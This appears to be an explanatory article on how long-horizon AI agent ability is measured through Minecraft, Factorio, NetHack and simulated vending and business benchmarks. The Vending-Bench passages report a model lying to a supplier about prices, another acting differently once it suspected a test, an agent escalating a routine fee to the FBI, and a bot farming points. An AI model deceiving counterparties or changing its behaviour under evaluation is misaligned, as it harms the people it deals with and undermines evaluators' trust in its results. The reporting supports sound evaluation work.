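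METR's ratings of test designs, a measure of judgement, have risen in a year, but nobody knows how much work it takes to get from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Improvement on these tasks could well be slower, because so much recent progress depends on automatic scoring. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but The Rundown AI warns that these gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

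OpenAI could test this more directly by saving a sample of its researchers' tasks, with the code from that time, and giving the same sample to each new agent. Changes in what researchers delegate would then not affect the trend. Researchers would still have to grade by hand the results that no program can check, and keep their standards constant as the agents improved.

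## Minecraft and Factorio: long chains of prerequisites

A game's software tracks exactly what a player has achieved, so games avoid the grading problem that makes research work hard to measure. Minecraft and Factorio are still difficult for AI agents, largely because most worthwhile goals depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

The classic goal in Minecraft is to mine a diamond. This requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, which requires a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and so on back to the first log from a tree. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) lists 12 milestones from log to diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or roughly 24,000 actions with a mouse and keyboard.

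If an agent passes each of 12 stages with probability 0.7, it will finish 0.7^12 of its runs, or about 1.4%. At 0.9 per stage it will finish 28%, so a moderate improvement at every stage makes a diamond 20 times as likely. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 only triples the success rate, to 89%, because there is less left to gain. The same arithmetic applies to the error rate per step, but here there are a few large stages instead of many small steps.

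The chain also limits how much an agent can learn from practice. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. If the diamond is the only reward, an agent that passes each stage 70% of the time gets that reward about once every 72 runs. An agent that passes each stage 20% of the time would need 244 million runs on average, and until then the reward would not distinguish good runs from bad ones. Researchers therefore usually reward each milestone the first time the agent reaches it in a run.

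An agent that acts at random may never reach even the first milestone, chopping a log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) report in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that this takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion attempts, even if it were already facing the tree.

An agent that fails at a stage can often try again. With two independent tries at each stage, a success rate of 0.7 per try becomes 0.91 per stage, and 32% of runs reach the diamond. With three tries, 72% do. The time limit and the penalty for dying can therefore matter as much as the agent's skill.

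### Learning from videos and from practice

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to get past the first milestones by imitating people. There are a huge number of Minecraft videos online, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid contractors to play while software logged their actions, and trained a model on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The model got 90.6% of key presses right. OpenAI then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on the labeled video to imitate the players. Training the second model took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

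The model trained by imitation chopped trees and made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. To improve it, OpenAI trained it on more videos of the early game, then used reinforcement learning over 1.3 million ten-minute games, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
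| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat people up to finding a diamond, but fell behind at the last item, the diamond pickaxe. It crafted the pickaxe in about one in eight of the runs in which it found a diamond, while people did so in four out of five.

Baker and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably. Without the extra early-game videos, it learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never smelted an ingot, probably because the imitator smelted ingots too rarely for a reward to reinforce it. When they removed a penalty for drifting away from the imitator's behaviour, progress stalled after 100,000 games, probably because the agent forgot later skills while practising the early ones.

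Training on more video improved the models' crafting in jumps. Without further training, models trained on up to 5,000 hours of video made no crafting tables. After extra training on house-building, only the model that had seen all 70,000 hours made stone tools. Measuring either item alone would therefore have shown no progress through large increases in data.

DreamerV3, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, learned without any human play. The agent receives a small image of the game, along with its inventory and health, and learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. It then practises on short sequences that the world model generates, while another network estimates later rewards. In all ten training runs, the agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor.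 Three other algorithms found no diamonds in the same number of steps.

DreamerV3's task was easier than OpenAI's in some ways. The agent could craft an item with a single command. Blocks also broke within a few steps, because an untrained agent acting at random would never hold the button down long enough to break them at normal speed.

The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of its games at the end of training, although every run found at least one. The agent averaged 9.1 points per game, at one point per milestone with small adjustments for health. If all 12 stages were equally hard, a 0.4% success rate would imply a 63% chance of passing each one and an average of only 1.7 milestones per game. The agent must therefore have passed the early stages nearly every time and failed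 mostly at the last few. The best of the other algorithms averaged 7.1 points, so DreamerV3's lead looks much smaller in milestones than in diamonds.

The tests of DreamerV3's components used environments other than Minecraft. Across 14 tasks, the agent relied mainly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on learning to predict rewards. In Crafter and a 3D maze, scores rose steadily as the network grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and larger networks needed less practice. This is one of the few controlled measurements of how model size affects performance in this kind of game, though it does not cover the full Minecraft chain.

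A successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play and let the agent practise only inside that model. They then tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games, using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The agent received a fixed series of prompts naming the next item to seek, so it did not have to work out the chain of prerequisites itself.

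Practice inside the world model improved most on imitation alone at the hardest milestones, as expected from the chain arithmetic. An agent that started from Gemma 3, a general text-and-image model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after imitating the same recordings.

### Agents that write programs

Large language models have already learned the order of the prerequisites from their training text. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft without further training. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation and wrote a program to carry it out. If the game reported a problem, such as two missing planks, GPT-4 revised the program. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete, and after four failed rounds the agent moved on to another task.

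Voyager saved each successful program in a library, where later programs could call it. Once it had a working program for making a stone shovel, for example, it could treat that procedure as a single step. The chain of items stayed the same, but the agent had fewer new steps to get right.

In three runs of up to 160 rounds each, Voyager made iron tools every time, after 21 rounds on average, and made a diamond tool once. Without its skill library, it took 29 rounds on average to make iron tools and never made a diamond tool, though the single diamond success with the library could easily be luck. The library's benefit was clearer in a new world, where Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts, after 36 rounds on average.

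Newer agents have far surpassed these results. But Voyager and many of its successors get help from Mineflayer, the software library that carries out their commands. Mineflayer can search all the terrain loaded around the player for diamond ore, including ore buried in solid rock, so the agent can go straight to a diamond it has never seen.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving six language models the same harness and changing only the information available to the agent and its tools. One version limited this information to what the agent had recently seen or touched, while the other included everything in the loaded terrain. Each model played 50 one-hour games per version, on a chain of 22 milestones that includes getting a diamond and ends with reaching the game's final region.

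When three mid-sized models were given information only about what was in view, they made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached the diamond in 32% to 40%. They reached obsidian, a rock that forms where lava meets water, in at most 4% of runs. When they were given full information about the terrain, they reached the diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. The table shows one of these models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six. The Nether is a second world that players enter through a portal made of obsidian.

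| Agent and conditions | Diamond | Obsidian | Nether |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, knows only what it has seen | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, same but with twice the time | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, same hour but can see through rock | 86% | 46% | 14% |
| Kimi, knows only what it has seen | 72% | 12% | 0% |

Using a better model helped more than doubling the available time, but letting the agent see through rock helped most. Hiding buried ore from the language model made little difference if the tools could still find it. In that setup, DeepSeek reached the diamond in 80% of runs. A high score in Minecraft may therefore reflect a search that the harness did for the agent.

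Tests of separate stages support the same conclusion. Yi and colleagues started DeepSeek at various points in the chain with everything it needed for the next stage. When the stage didn't require finding a hidden target, the agent succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with limited knowledge and 149 of 150 with full knowledge. When it had to find iron, diamonds, obsidian or a buried structure, it succeeded in 41 attempts with limited knowledge and 125 with full knowledge. These tests used a single world, so the exact numbers may not hold in others.

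People who used the same commands and the same limited information found the diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for DeepSeek. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the agent's limits rather than the environment's. The agents knew how deep to dig but were worse at deciding where to look and when to give up on an area.

DeepSeek did better at the iron stage when it had more chances to recover from failure. It passed the stage in only half of the separate attempts, which lasted ten minutes of game time and ended if the agent died. In the full runs, where the agent had an hour and respawned after dying, it made an iron pickaxe 92% of the time.

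### Reaching the end of the game

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a team of AI agents had completed Minecraft, which means killing the Ender Dragon in the game's final region. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general coding agent a one-paragraph objective and the standard Mineflayer library, but no strategy, roles or ready-made skills. The team wrote 2,783 programs and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The four agents' use of the model cost about $520 at list prices.

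Progress slowed sharply along the chain of 13 steps. Within two hours the agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether. They then spent more than six hours getting the blaze powder they needed to find and open the way to the dragon. They opened the final portal after 13 hours, and the fight took nearly 14 more. The dragon kept returning to full health because ten crystals were healing it, but no agent pointed this out until about 21 hours into the run. Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so the agents probably failed to use what they knew at the right moment.

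The agents died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. The team could recover from these failures because dead players return to life, the team's buildings and chests survive, and teammates can pick up dropped items. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes needed to open the final portal, and another collected them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. If deaths had been permanent, a team with the same skills would have had almost no chance of succeeding.

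This was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it can't show how often such a team would succeed. Mineflayer also let the agents detect blocks behind solid rock, which probably saved them much of the searching that the agents in EviCraft failed at. Faldor and colleagues mention a community project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty, but that agent had 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft.

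Agents that play from the screen are further behind. SIMA 2, another Google DeepMind system, uses a keyboard and mouse in many 3D games. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent clearly outperformed its predecessor in two games it was not trained on, Minecraft and the survival game ASKA. People new to these games also found the tasks difficult. Success on separate tasks in an unfamiliar game is evidence that skills transfer, but it does not show that an agent could complete a dozen such tasks in sequence.

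### Factorio

In Minecraft, a player who has made an iron pickaxe has passed that milestone for good. A Factorio player builds production lines, and all their stages have to keep working at the same time. An electronic circuit, for example, needs iron plates and copper cable, each of which depends on its own mines and furnaces. If there is enough iron for 60 circuits a minute but only enough copper for 30, the factory makes 30, and increasing the iron supply would not raise output.

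*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tested language models that play by writing programs. Its "lab-play" setting has 24 tasks with fixed resources, so an agent can eventually complete them all. In "open-play", the agent builds the largest factory it can on a newly generated map, and the score has no maximum, so it can keep rising as agents improve.

The models showed promising skills over short stretches of lab-play, but they were poor at spatial reasoning and at diagnosing errors. In open play they discovered electric drills, which sped up their factories' growth, but they failed to automate electronic circuits. These results come from models of early 2025 and are weak evidence about current agents. They still show how an agent can keep raising its output while stuck at a low level of technology, by building more of what it already understands.

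### Fixed goals and free play

Yi and colleagues also tested free play by asking the same six models to collect as many different kinds of item as possible in two hours of game time. The order didn't matter, so an agent that couldn't find a diamond could collect flowers instead.

| Model, knowing only what it has seen | Points on the fixed chain (maximum 300) | Kinds of item in free play |
|---|---|---|
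| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154 | 137 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 140 | 119 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 138 | 94 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136 | 69 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122 | 55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46 | 19 |

The three Flash models look almost identical on the fixed chain because they all got stuck near the diamond. In free play, the best of them found 72% more kinds of item than the worst, and nearly all of that difference came from items they made from surface materials. Free play rewards breadth, so it can reveal differences that a fixed chain hides, but it can also give a high score to an agent that never gets past the hard stage. Full knowledge of the terrain raised the item counts of the five stronger models by only 12% to 37%, although it more than doubled DeepSeek's chance of getting a diamond.

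In free play, agents found new items more slowly as a run went on. If an agent found items at a constant rate, its average count over the run would be half its final count. DeepSeek's average was 69% of its final count, so most of its discoveries came early. Kimi's was 60%, so it slowed down less. The two had the same average, about 82 items, but Kimi finished 18 ahead, so DeepSeek must have led for part of the run, and a shorter test could have ranked DeepSeek above Kimi.

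On the fixed chain, how much a more capable model gains depends heavily on the milestone. Both models nearly always made an iron pickaxe, so the better model had little to gain there. After making one, Kimi had an estimated 73% chance of reaching the diamond within about 33 minutes, compared with 28% for DeepSeek. For the step from a diamond pickaxe to obsidian, the estimates were 21% and 7%. This is again roughly a threefold difference, but so few runs got that far that the true ratio could be very different. Neither model entered the Nether, so they did not differ on that milestone.

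## NetHack: permanent death and hidden information

The Minecraft agents that Faldor and colleagues tested could die hundreds of times and keep playing. In NetHack, the first death ends the game, and the next game starts in a new dungeon. To win, an agent must get through tens of thousands of turns without a fatal mistake.

### One life in an unfamiliar dungeon

To win NetHack, a player travels down more than 50 levels, takes the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest at the bottom, and carries it back to the surface. The player then passes through a further set of worlds, the Elemental Planes, and offers the amulet at the altar of their own god (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, 2026). Players call this ascending. According to *AutoMem* (2026), NetHack has more than 200 possible actions, compared with 33 in MiniHack, a set of short tasks built on the same game.

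The game hides much of what a player needs to know. The map appears only as the player explores it. Potions, scrolls and wands have vague descriptions such as "milky potion", and each game reshuffles which description goes with which effect. A player can identify a potion by drinking it, which can be dangerous but also useful. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a player who drinks a potion of paralysis and later throws the same kind at an enemy.

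Players also have to remember the right fact in time to save their character. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) remind their agents that prayer can resolve an emergency but takes a long time to become available again, and that many monsters won't attack someone standing on the engraved word "Elbereth".

In NetHack, a small risk of death on each turn compounds into a large one over a long game. If a win takes 37,000 turns and the risk is the same on every turn, the chance of surviving long enough to win is the chance of surviving one turn raised to the 37,000th power.

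| Risk of death per turn | Chance of surviving 37,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 32,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 64,000 | 56% |

Each row halves the risk. The first halving makes a win 100 times as likely, but a researcher who ran five games per agent would almost certainly see no wins before or after it. The later halvings would look like a sudden breakthrough. In a real game the risk is far from constant, since a new character is easily killed, but the general pattern should hold.

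### How much of the result is luck

On public NetHack servers, players win roughly one game in a hundred, counting beginners' games and abandoned ones. The best players have won more than 20 games in a row. Someone who won half of their games would have about one chance in a million of winning any given 20 in a row, and someone who won 80% would have about one in a hundred. Record streaks exaggerate a typical expert's reliability because they are the best results from a great many attempts. Even so, these players must win the large majority of their games, so bad luck alone rarely makes a game unwinnable.

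Ryan and colleagues used a software-testing tool sold by their company, Antithesis, on NetHack. The tool searches through a program's possible states, and within five minutes it finds a winning sequence of play on nearly 80% of seeds (the numbers from which the game generates its dungeons). Because the search can abandon a sequence that ends in death and try another, the result shows that most dungeons can be won, but it doesn't measure how often a player with one life would win them. Some of the other 20% may need a longer search.

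In 2019, a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won by predicting the game's random numbers, and Ryan and colleagues say this is still the fastest win on one popular server. The game becomes much easier when a program can foresee or undo bad outcomes, so most of the difficulty for ordinary players seems to come from having to commit to a move before they know its result.

### Hand-written bots and learned agents

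In 2020, Küttler and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game that AI programs can play at high speed. Agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning did badly in it. According to Paglieri and colleagues, such agents rarely receive a reward, and when they do, they struggle to identify which of thousands of earlier actions earned it.

The NetHack Challenge, a contest at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, compared learned agents with hand-written ones. The winner, a hand-written bot called AutoAscend, had a median score of roughly 5,000 points, about three times that of the best learned agent. No entry came close to winning the game. Hand-written bots have the advantage of applying rules such as "pray when health runs low" on every turn. Three years later, Paglieri and colleagues still considered a hand-written program the best NetHack agent.

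In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learned agent could catch up with AutoAscend by copying it on a larger scale. They trained neural networks of various sizes to predict the bot's next action from recordings of its games. As they increased training computation, the prediction error (or loss) fell along a power law and the average game score rose. Jones had found similarly regular gains from computation in Hex, a far simpler game.

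They then used the fitted curves to forecast how large a model and how much data they would need to match the bot's average of about 10,000 points. This average is well above the median because a few very good games raise it. The large agent they trained using these forecasts scored about 1.5 times as much as the best earlier learned agents, but still far less than the bot. One possible reason is that AutoAscend keeps internal records of what it has seen and plans to do, while the imitator sees only the screen and the resulting actions. A small error can also lead the imitator into situations that the recordings don't cover because the bot never got into them.

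Even a perfect copy of AutoAscend would have been a weak player, because AutoAscend was strong only compared with other programs and its typical game ended long before the bottom of the dungeon. The study therefore shows that scores rise steadily with computation over the early part of the game, but it gives little idea of how much computation a win would take.

### Measuring progress without points

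NetHack's own score is a poor guide to how close a player came to winning. Players earn points for killing monsters, collecting gold and even eating, and Paglieri and colleagues note that people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. A player can also gain points without advancing in the game. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (2026) describes a bot that reached first place on a public leaderboard, with 29.9 million points, by repeatedly summoning krakens and killing them for experience.

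The BALROG benchmark replaces points with a measure based on records of human games. For each dungeon level, Paglieri and colleagues calculated the share of players who went on to win after reaching it. They did the same for each experience level, which rises as a character kills monsters. An agent's progress is the share for the deepest dungeon level it reached or the share for its highest experience level, whichever is higher. The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

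A score of 20% therefore means that the agent reached a point from which about one person in five goes on to win. The agent's own chance is probably much lower. People who reach a deep level have usually collected good armour and weapons first, whereas an agent can run down the stairs unprepared, earn the same score and die a few turns later. The measure also gives no direct credit for useful detours. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that players often go back to earlier levels or enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines. Equipment from these detours improves the chance of winning, but it raises the score only if it later helps the agent get deeper or gain experience.

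### Language models from 2024 to 2026

In the first BALROG tests, in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with average progress of 1.57% over five games. It was trained to reason before answering, but that training alone did not ensure a higher score. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini averaged 0.36% on BALROG's results page, about the same as GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached about 7% with a richer harness.

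Most of the later figures are for an agent's best game. Fox and colleagues collected several of these and added their own.

| Model | Harness | Progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox, made for NetHack | 12.6% | Best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG's standard harness | 20.6% | Best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 | Coding agent with a full log | 25.7% | Best first game of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 | Same, with five tries at one dungeon | 40.8% | Best game in 10 sets of five |

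Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 20.6% with o1-preview's 1.57% would exaggerate the improvement, because the first is the best result from five games and the second is an average. If GPT-6 Astra had scored nothing in its other four games, it would have averaged 4.1%. Its average must therefore be between 4.1% and 20.6%, or 2.6 to 13 times o1-preview's.

On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack. Kenny (2026), who described the game in the blog post *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by an agent based on a language model. The agent played a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter, on a public server and took 37,140 turns to win. It was the agent's third attempt, and the first had come close. Kenny had spent months building a NetHack harness by hand, but the winning agent wrote its own, and Kenny did not read the code.

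Ryan and colleagues are less impressed, describing the wins by bots and AI agents so far, including this one, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and on roles suited to beginners. Three games are too few to estimate Astra's win rate precisely. An agent that wins 1% of its games has only a 3% chance of winning at least once in three attempts, so Astra is probably better than the average human player with this character. But that chance is 27% for an agent that wins 10% of its games and 66% for one that wins 30%, so either rate is plausible. The win is also weaker evidence because other people were presumably trying too, and would have been less likely to write about a loss.

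The early models did much better on BALROG's shorter games than on NetHack. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 39% on TextWorld, a set of text adventures, and 34% on Baba Is AI, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. It scored 10% on MiniHack and 0.4% on NetHack. All of these games except NetHack take around a hundred turns.

The gap persisted as the models improved. Migdał and Grabowski found in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that the two models could solve almost every level in the first two stages of Baba Is You, the commercial game on which Baba Is AI is based, though they took much longer than people do. But Fox and colleagues found GPT-5.6 weak in its first game of NetHack. Unlike NetHack, where death is permanent, Baba Is You lets players undo their mistakes.

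Permanent death on its own does not keep today's models from winning. Slay the Spire, a card game with random encounters, also gives the player one life per run. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) reports that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, they win at most 20%. A run is far shorter than a game of NetHack, so an agent can take much more risk per decision and still win, though harder settings reduce how much risk it can take.

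### Why early progress was so slow

Early models usually failed despite having the relevant knowledge. In 2024, models often walked up the stairs out of the first level, which immediately ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked the same models about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that it would be fatal. Models also ate rotten food despite knowing it could kill them, and some died from overeating even though the prompt had warned them about it.

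Paglieri and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap", and it fits the evidence better. The models had the relevant facts but didn't use them when choosing what to do, a problem the Minecraft team also had with the dragon. Harness designers have learned to work around some of these failures. For example, Fox and colleagues told their agents in the instructions that taking the up staircase on the first level ends the run. Kenny also describes models that could explain a monster or a resistance but then failed to use the explanation in play. On the winning run, however, the agent could consult outside material, including the game's source code. That access may have contributed to the win, and nobody has repeated the run without it.

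Agents also had poor spatial sense. They often let monsters corner them when they should have retreated into a corridor. In MiniHack, no model solved any of the Boxoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boulders onto targets and can get one permanently stuck against a wall. Showing the models a picture of the game did not reliably help. GPT-4o's score on Baba Is AI fell from 34% to 19% with images, and its NetHack score was 0.37% with or without them.

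But an agent can delegate much of the spatial work to ordinary code. The Glyphbox harness finds paths and explores levels automatically, but GPT-5.2 got no further than 12.6% in 37 games with it. So spatial errors can't account for most of the remaining distance to a win, at least for models of that generation.

The harness matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's best game reached 20.6% with the standard harness, which supplies the last 16 observations and no tools, but the same model won with a harness it designed itself. The winning run also had the source code and a favourable character, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Still, it suggests that the standard test greatly understated what the model could do. It also complicates the idea of a return to capability, because the better model contributed partly by designing a better harness.

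Fox and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, giving the same model a coding harness with or without a searchable log of everything that had happened. The log improved results only modestly in the first game. Each agent then had four more tries at the same dungeon. For GPT-5.6, the best of the five tries averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi, a weaker model in this test, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%.

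When the dungeon is repeated, an agent can use notes from earlier deaths to learn hidden information, such as where the stairs are and what is waiting near them. Some agents with the log scored below 5% in their first game or two and later reached between 20% and 40%. Their skill at the game had presumably changed very little, but they had a better idea of what lay ahead, which a player in a normal game never gets.

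The progression scale compresses early gains. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game in the 2024 tests, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its average over five games was 0.48%, with a standard error of also 0.48%. The two can be equal only if four of the games scored zero, so the best one must have scored about 2.4%. Seven of the 13 models that played from text alone averaged exactly zero, so their scores don't show whether some were better than others.

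The scale was not the main reason for the low scores, though. The same models also did badly in MiniHack, where an agent gets full marks for finishing a short task. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished 15% of the tasks. The scale may have hidden improvement among the weakest models, but in 2024 the agents were bad at the game.

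## Simulated businesses: staying coherent for a year

One bad decision can end a NetHack game, but a business usually survives a bad decision and just earns less, so the owner has to keep making reasonable choices for months. Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, so that every step is easy and the difficulty comes from the length of the run.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It first searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. Overnight, GPT-4o writes their replies, using real information about each company. To place an order, the agent sends the products and quantities it wants, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storage room a few days later. A second AI agent acts as an on-site worker who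 fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash on request.

Each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A formula determines how much customers buy. GPT-4o gives every product a reference price, a typical number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The simulator then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

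Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who played once for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet made a profit in only three of its runs, and its worst run ended at $476. The three profitable runs must have averaged at least $3,360, so the overall average doesn't represent either group well. o3-mini made a profit in four of five runs but averaged only $907. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days.

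### Breakdowns after a misread delivery

Many of the failed runs went wrong at the same point. After placing an order, the agent received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the on-site worker to load them. The goods sometimes came later in the day, so the worker reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for other explanations and often never went back to running the business.

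In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided to close the business after about 18 days, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began typing out the names of tools instead of calling them, and it made no tool calls in the remaining 1,300 or so messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also stopped working for a long time, but eventually noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales. The original mistake cost almost nothing, but the failure to recover from it ruined these runs.

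Losing sight of older messages does not seem to explain why the agents broke down. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so Backlund and Petersson compared the day this window filled up with the day sales stopped. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its window was full.

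Nine data points are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, so the individual cases are better evidence. They show that a full window was not the usual trigger. Losing a message it needed could still have hurt Sonnet's performance weeks later.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. It keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 fee, but a run lasts a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds, but the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock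 doesn't count and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

| Leading model | Date | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | About $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | By August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | $15,515 |

The best balance rose about 2.8-fold in ten months. Over the same period, time horizons on software tasks would have risen almost sevenfold at METR's central estimate of tenfold growth a year. Balances are measured in dollars and time horizons in hours, so this comparison doesn't show that returns are shrinking. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the balances of the record-setting models, and it rises by $822 a month.

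Andon Labs also estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. It started with the most profitable product that agents had found in early runs and assumed that a good player could negotiate the supplier's price down by half. It then allowed about 60 days for the player to learn from sales data how best to fill the machine. On these assumptions, the business would earn $206 a day for the remaining 302 days. GPT-6 Astra earned about $41 a day on average.

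The $63,000 is a calculation, not the result of a person playing the game, although Epoch AI, which republishes the results, treats it as a measure of skilled human performance. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed discount. For a product that costs $2 and sells for $4, halving the cost raises the profit on each sale from $2 to $3. If the player got no discount on such a product, the estimate would fall by a third, to about $42,000.

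The strongest agents no longer seem to have much trouble staying coherent. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers. Astra's average has a margin of ±$1,074. Even if that is a standard error, the standard deviation between runs would be only about 15% of the average. In the first Vending-Bench, the same model could earn thousands of dollars in one run and sell nothing in the next.

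### Why newer models sometimes earn less

Several newer models earned less than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, nearly $2,000 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422.

The agent's willingness to deceive may explain some of these differences. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. At 20 sodas a day, that lie would save the agent about $2,500 over the rest of the year. Opus 4.8 deceived suppliers less than earlier Claude models did, which may have cost it money. But an agent can get a high score without lying, because Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

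An agent can also earn less when it suspects it is being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a test and recalled how the original paper modelled demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. A low balance can therefore reflect a model's response to a suspected test as well as its ability to run a business.

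### Three harder businesses

Researchers released three more demanding simulations in 2026. The first, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), gives agents a start-up with eight employees to run for a year. The agent accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to them and pays monthly salaries. About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the simulator at least triples the work, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own past failures, and it sees only its last 20 turns and any notes it has written.

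*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop that can list 50 products at a time, chosen from nearly 99,000 real ones on the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The shop holds no stock. It pays the supplier as soon as a customer orders, but receives the customer's money only some time after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two harnesses, three times per combination, for a total of 48 runs.

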